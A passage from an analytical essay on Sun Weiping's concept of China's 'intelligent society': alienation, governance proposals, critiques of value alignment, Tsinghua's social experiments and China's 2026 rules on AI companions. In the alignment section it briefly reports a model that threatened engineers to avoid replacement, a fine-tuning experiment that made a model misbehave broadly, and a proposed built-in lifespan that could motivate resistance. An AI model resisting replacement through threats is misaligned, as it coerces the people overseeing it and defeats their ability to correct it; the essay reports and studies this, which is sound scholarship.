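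Sun describes the remaining feature as "human-machine collaboration or human-machine integration", which are two quite different things. A translator who corrects a machine's draft is collaborating with it and can leave it at the end of the working day, unlike someone with a chip in their brain. Wang Shuixing expects brain-computer interfaces and networks of linked brains to make both individuals and groups more intelligent. Sun's own example, in the article on humanities research, is closer to collaboration. He asks how working with machines will separate researchers by ability, who will own the results, and who will still count as a qualified researcher.

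### Whether the society is new

Digitalisation and virtualisation were already features of the information and network societies that earlier writers described. Sun's claim that the intelligent society is an epoch-making change must therefore rest mainly on intelligentisation and the merging of human and machine work.

Shi's distinction between social change and social transformation is useful here. Social change goes on slowly all the time, but a transformation is a turning point at which small changes add up to a change in kind in the economy, daily life and what people value. Shi sees a qualitative leap from the information society to the intelligent society and calls the intelligent society a brand-new social form. But Shi also writes that, viewed over a long enough stretch of history, the intelligent society is the mature and advanced stage of the information society.

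This is less contradictory than it sounds, because Sun and Shi could agree on every fact about China since 1990 and still count the stages of society differently. In 2016 the Japanese government announced a "Society 5.0" to follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. Sun counts only four stages because he treats the information society as an early glimpse of the intelligent one, whereas Shi can treat the intelligent society as late information society.

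Shi also suggests a more measurable difference, which is that productivity grew by addition in agricultural society and by multiplication in industrial society, and grows exponentially in intelligent society. Shi calls this a rough assessment and gives no figures. The distinction between multiplication and exponential growth is also mathematically weak, because anything that multiplies by the same factor every decade is already growing exponentially. A lasting jump in the growth rate would be a clearer sign of a new stage.

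*迈向智能社会* (Towards an Intelligent Society), the opening chapter of a Tsinghua University Press book, takes the boldest view. It holds that AI has overturned the basic logic by which societies run and has created an entirely new form of society. It also observes that people divide history differently because they disagree about what drives it. That seems right, and it means that a list of features alone cannot settle whether the intelligent society is a new form.

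For Hu and Wang Xiaochun, automation is still the driver. They begin with Marx's factory, where the worker becomes an organ of the machine. The French thinker Jacques Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought that by the middle of the twentieth century technology had come to shape the whole of society. Hu and Wang Xiaochun say networks and AI have now produced "cyber society", which others may call "intelligent society" if they prefer. They grant that it is new for AI to manage relations between people, and that machines now produce meaning as well as goods. But they see the same mechanism at work when shoppers keep the network running by checking in, completing tasks and collecting coupons, much as factory workers kept the machines running.

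If they are right, Sun's "new alienation" is largely the old one, which has spread from the factory to the rest of life. This would help Sun's account of people who are not at work, whose dependence on technology is otherwise hard to call alienation. It would not help with the digital poor, because an organ is part of the body, while the system can do without the digital poor.

Whether the intelligent society is new therefore depends partly on employment. Earlier automation displaced many workers, but industry as a whole still needed huge amounts of human labour. If new tasks keep most people in work, Hu and Wang Xiaochun's long history of automation describes the change well enough, but Sun will have a good case for a new form of society if production comes to need very few people. The American and Danish studies do not show job losses on that scale.

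## Proposals for governing the transition, 2022 to 2026

Sun wants people to act on the risks of AI before all of them have arrived, so his advice does not depend on clearer employment figures. In the abstract of the 2022 article, he calls on people to build an ideal society, to develop themselves, and to create an "ecological system" in which humans and intelligent machines evolve together. In the 2024 lecture, according to Chongqing University, he asked for recognition of the value and rights of labour, education reform, and harmonious collaboration between people and machines.

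Sun writes that "we" must act but names no ministry, court or employer, so the table lists the institutions whose help each proposal would probably need.

| Proposal | Risk it answers | Who would have to act | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an ideal society | Intelligent systems dominate people | Legislators and governments | Who owns the systems and who can challenge them |
| Develop human beings themselves | People lose their sense of being conscious agents | Schools and individuals | Whether this means education or also altering bodies and brains |
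| Let humans and machines evolve together | AI becomes an alien force | AI developers and regulators | Which changes in people count as progress |
| Recognise the value and rights of labour | Displaced workers sink into insecurity | Legislators, courts and employers | Which rights, and whether people without jobs have them |
| Reform education | Skills no longer match jobs | Education ministries and universities | What work the new skills are for |
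| Have people work alongside machines | Machines replace people outright | Employers | Why an employer would keep the person if the machine is cheaper alone |

Education is the most practical of Sun's proposals, but it may not suit the problem. Retraining helps people whose skills don't match the available jobs, whereas Sun's digital poor are people for whom the economy has no use. A fifty-year-old shoe worker might retrain as a bookkeeper just as software takes over bookkeeping. Sun's remedy is also close to the retraining he counted as part of the harm in 2018, when he complained that it used up workers' free time.

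Sun also wants education to produce "new era individuals" attuned to historical trends, which puts the burden of adapting on people. Tong Shijun (2026), a philosopher at East China Normal University, gives a reason for caution in *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻* (roughly, "The Age of AI Challenges Human Dignity and Also Displays It"). Tong, who is not writing about Sun, recalls the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley's warning that a society that weeds out its weak and unlucky members destroys the bonds between people. Even if schools train everyone for the intelligent society, those who fail to adapt will still need support.

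"Rights of labour" could mean a right to a job, to an income without one, or to a say in how software runs the job. The courier with a thirty-minute deadline mostly needs a say, while a porter replaced by a robot needs a job or an income. A right to a job may oblige a company to keep people doing what machines do better, but the company could still automate the work if people had only a right to an income.

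The ideal society is the vaguest proposal, though an answer to Liu's argument about ownership would belong there. Sun says it should aim at Marx's "all-round and free development" of human beings but does not describe its property system. A later remark may go slightly further. According to the Marxism Research Network, Sun argued that people can resolve the basic social contradictions of the intelligent era only by turning them into a force for development. Marxists normally use "basic contradictions" for the conflicts between productive forces and relations of production, and between the economy and the political order built on it. Ownership is therefore part of the subject, but Sun does not say in the remark whether or how it should change.

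### When people disagree about values

Values can't easily steer the transition, because the people affected want different things. In food delivery, the customer wants hot food, the courier wants to get home uninjured, and the company wants to beat its rivals. On the usual Chinese definition of value, a delivery deadline has positive value for the customer and the company, because it meets their needs, and negative value for the courier. This describes the conflict accurately but doesn't help settle it. Sun should also expect more such conflicts, because he and Li Yang wrote in 2019 that the internet leads people to decide moral questions more independently.

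The aim of free development for everyone helps to rank some competing claims. It plausibly puts a courier's safety above getting a customer's order delivered ten minutes sooner. It is less useful when both sides can appeal to it, for example when one parent wants an AI tutor to free a child from bad teaching and another wants children to learn to think unaided.

The expert commission that Sun proposed in 2018 could at least reach a decision. But experts in AI or law have no special insight into how to weigh faster deliveries against injuries to couriers. Couriers would have more reason to accept the commission's rulings if they had seats on it.

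### Evolving together, or aligning machines with people

AI developers usually approach the problem through value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Sun has no known work on alignment, but his idea of joint evolution resembles two Chinese critiques of it. Neither critique cites him.

In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in March 2024, Xia (2025) distinguishes two ways a machine can go wrong. A limited system may follow an instruction literally because it misses what the speaker left unsaid, whereas a superintelligence may understand the instruction perfectly and still pursue its own aims. Xia uses "value alignment" only for the problem of misunderstanding, and proposes "value symbiosis" for living with machines that have their own aims.

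Xia doubts that alignment is desirable, because people have no single set of values, and building one into machines could entrench the dominant group. Xia also doubts that it is possible, using an argument from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Much of common sense is bodily skill, such as knowing how close to stand to a stranger in a lift, and neither text nor feedback conveys much of it. Even a machine that had stored it all would still have to identify which parts matter at a given moment.

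Xia illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot must fetch a battery from a room that contains a time bomb, but the battery and the bomb are on the same cart, so it wheels out both. A second, cleverer robot works out the consequences of its actions, and is still deducing irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. A third runs out of time while sorting the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones. In Xia's view, people avoid this problem because their bodies have needs, which make some facts matter more than others. A machine with common sense would therefore need a fragile body that it has to maintain.

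Language models have weakened this argument considerably. They learned mostly from text and have no body to maintain, yet most would now point out the bomb. Xia accepts that a machine with needs may form values hostile to people. If machines can get common sense without needs, there is much less reason to take that risk.

Xia proposes two principles for anyone who does build it, mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Under mutual benefit, humans and machines occupy different niches and depend on each other. Machines might live in deserts, haul bricks and sweep floors, while people write poems, do philosophy and generate the electricity that machines run on. Under mutual recognition, each side values the other for its own sake, because wars are often about faith and respect as well as resources. This requires machines capable of empathy, and some shared world in which the two sides can understand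 each other.

The division of labour already looks doubtful, because Sun's lecture gave poetry and music as examples of what machines can create, and some people now earn a living hauling bricks. Mutual dependence would also have to be enforced, since a superintelligence could presumably learn to run a power station. Xia acknowledges this by advising people not to let it control every resource or become more versatile than they are. Such limits are a form of control, which symbiosis was supposed to make less necessary. Xia also concedes that successful symbiosis could lead to human degeneration and obsolescence, which is close to what Sun fears.

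In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) worry about people aligning themselves with machines, which they call "reverse value alignment". They describe three stages. People first trust a system because it behaves well in tests or its maker advertises it as ethical. Then they hand over their judgement and learn to think and speak in the ways the machine handles best. Finally, they neglect whatever a machine cannot calculate and prize thinking that resembles AI's. A courier who used to take pride in knowing the streets, for example, might come to judge a day only by the percentage of orders delivered on time.

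Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue point out that no machine has to intend any of this. Their final stage is a good candidate for Sun Weiping's new alienation, and they too write of AI becoming an alien force. But they have little evidence that people's values are shifting in this way, and learning to phrase a question for a chatbot is not much of a moral change. They have better evidence that alignment is fragile, citing a 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning a seemingly aligned model on a narrow coding task made it misbehave well beyond that task.

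One proposal is to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. AI would be part of the chain of legal responsibility and could face sanctions. Robot bodies would let it learn values from more than text. Designers would also limit each system's lifespan, abilities, resources and influence, for instance with a decay function that gradually lowers its performance until it stops working.

Limits on resources and influence make sense whether or not AI is a subject. The limit on lifespan is riskier. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue themselves mention a report from the AI company Anthropic of a model that threatened engineers to avoid being replaced, and a built-in expiry date could give such a model the same motive. Sanctions against software might also mean too light a penalty for the company that deployed it.

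Reverse alignment is also a kind of joint evolution, since people and machines change together, but the people change for the worse. Sun Weiping's proposal therefore needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Tong's fairly simple test is whether people still decide for themselves. Tong thinks a right decision you make yourself differs in kind from one someone else makes for you, and that AI should be an assistant or at most an agent, but never a master. This test fits Sun's concern for freedom better than either critique of alignment does. It would rule out dispatch software that no courier can question and allow translation software whose user checks the draft, but it does nothing for translators who have lost their jobs.

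### Social experiments

Tsinghua University in Beijing founded an institute in 2019 to run social experiments with AI. Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025) records a session at a United Nations forum where the university presented its work. China now has 92 national experimental bases, including the university's primary school, which uses AI to plan lessons and monitor the campus environment. Su Jun, a Tsinghua professor, said that a government programme launched in 2021 had involved more than 2,000 uses of AI and about 30,000 participants.

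Su shares Sun's fear that people will become slaves of technology. But Su calls technological innovation the "one and only" choice in the face of risk, while Sun also asks for changes in society and in people.

Good experiments could fill some of the gaps in Sun's proposals. A city could give couriers forty minutes per delivery in half its districts and thirty in the rest, then compare injuries, earnings and complaints. The results would show the drawbacks of the extra ten minutes and who bore them, which might resolve some of the disagreement. People would still have to decide how many late dinners to accept to prevent one injury.

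The programme's first book is less informative, because it tells ten stories of AI improving life in places such as Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, and cannot show how often similar projects fail. Local trials are also a poor way to test for mass unemployment, Sun's largest worry. A porter who loses a job in one town may find another in the next, so the problem could remain invisible until the technology had spread everywhere.

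### China's measures of 2026

The Chinese government has begun to regulate some of the harms that concern Sun, but nothing indicates that he influenced it. News reports on the 2026 measures do not mention him. The government was also interested in the intelligent society before Sun defined it. According to the Tsinghua University Press book, the State Council's 2017 plan for AI made building such a society one of its main tasks.

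The most detailed measure covers AI companions, meaning chatbots that act as a friend, relative or lover. Five government departments issued it on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) gives its scope as services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuous emotional interaction. The measure aims to balance innovation with safety and the public interest, according to *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors*, a news item on the website of the People's Government of Hunan Province (2026).

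Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, as Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) explains in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！*. With users of any age, they may not encourage emotional dependence that damages real relationships, manipulate people into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Companies with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment.

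This makes Sun's "covert domination" more precise. A company that designs a companion so that lonely users cannot bear to leave is at least trying to control them. Lawmakers can address that design without deciding whether everyone who depends on technology is alienated.

It also shows that, in practice, the state settles disagreements about values. The list of banned content in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, a report on the website of the state news agency Xinhua (2026), puts threats to national security and attempts to overthrow the socialist system before self-harm. The rules protect lonely teenagers as well as the political order. They also encourage companies to develop companions for the elderly, so officials evidently think some emotional reliance on machines is acceptable.

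Companies reacted by withdrawing services. National Business Daily (2026) reports in *AI拟人化新规正式落地* that the companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qianwen announced an end to user-made agents from 15 July, and that Tencent had removed a similar feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the withdrawals to the cost of compliance and to uncertainty about what counts as "emotional" interaction. He also thought that private conversations would be hard to supervise and that nobody yet knew how well the rules would work.

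The measures on employment are less well documented. Tong, drawing on a *New York Times* article by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, mentions an April court ruling that companies may not dismiss workers because AI has replaced them. Tong does not name the court or give the facts of the case. Such a ruling would give the "rights of labour" some definite content, but only for people who already have jobs. Companies could still leave posts empty when people retire, and they might hire fewer people if they expected dismissals to be difficult. Young people looking for a first job would gain little and might end up worse off, and the American study found that their prospects in exposed occupations had already worsened.

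Tong also mentions a national employment plan from June that promotes using AI in employment policy and job services. Better job matching could help people with skills employers want find work faster, but it cannot create jobs for the digital poor.
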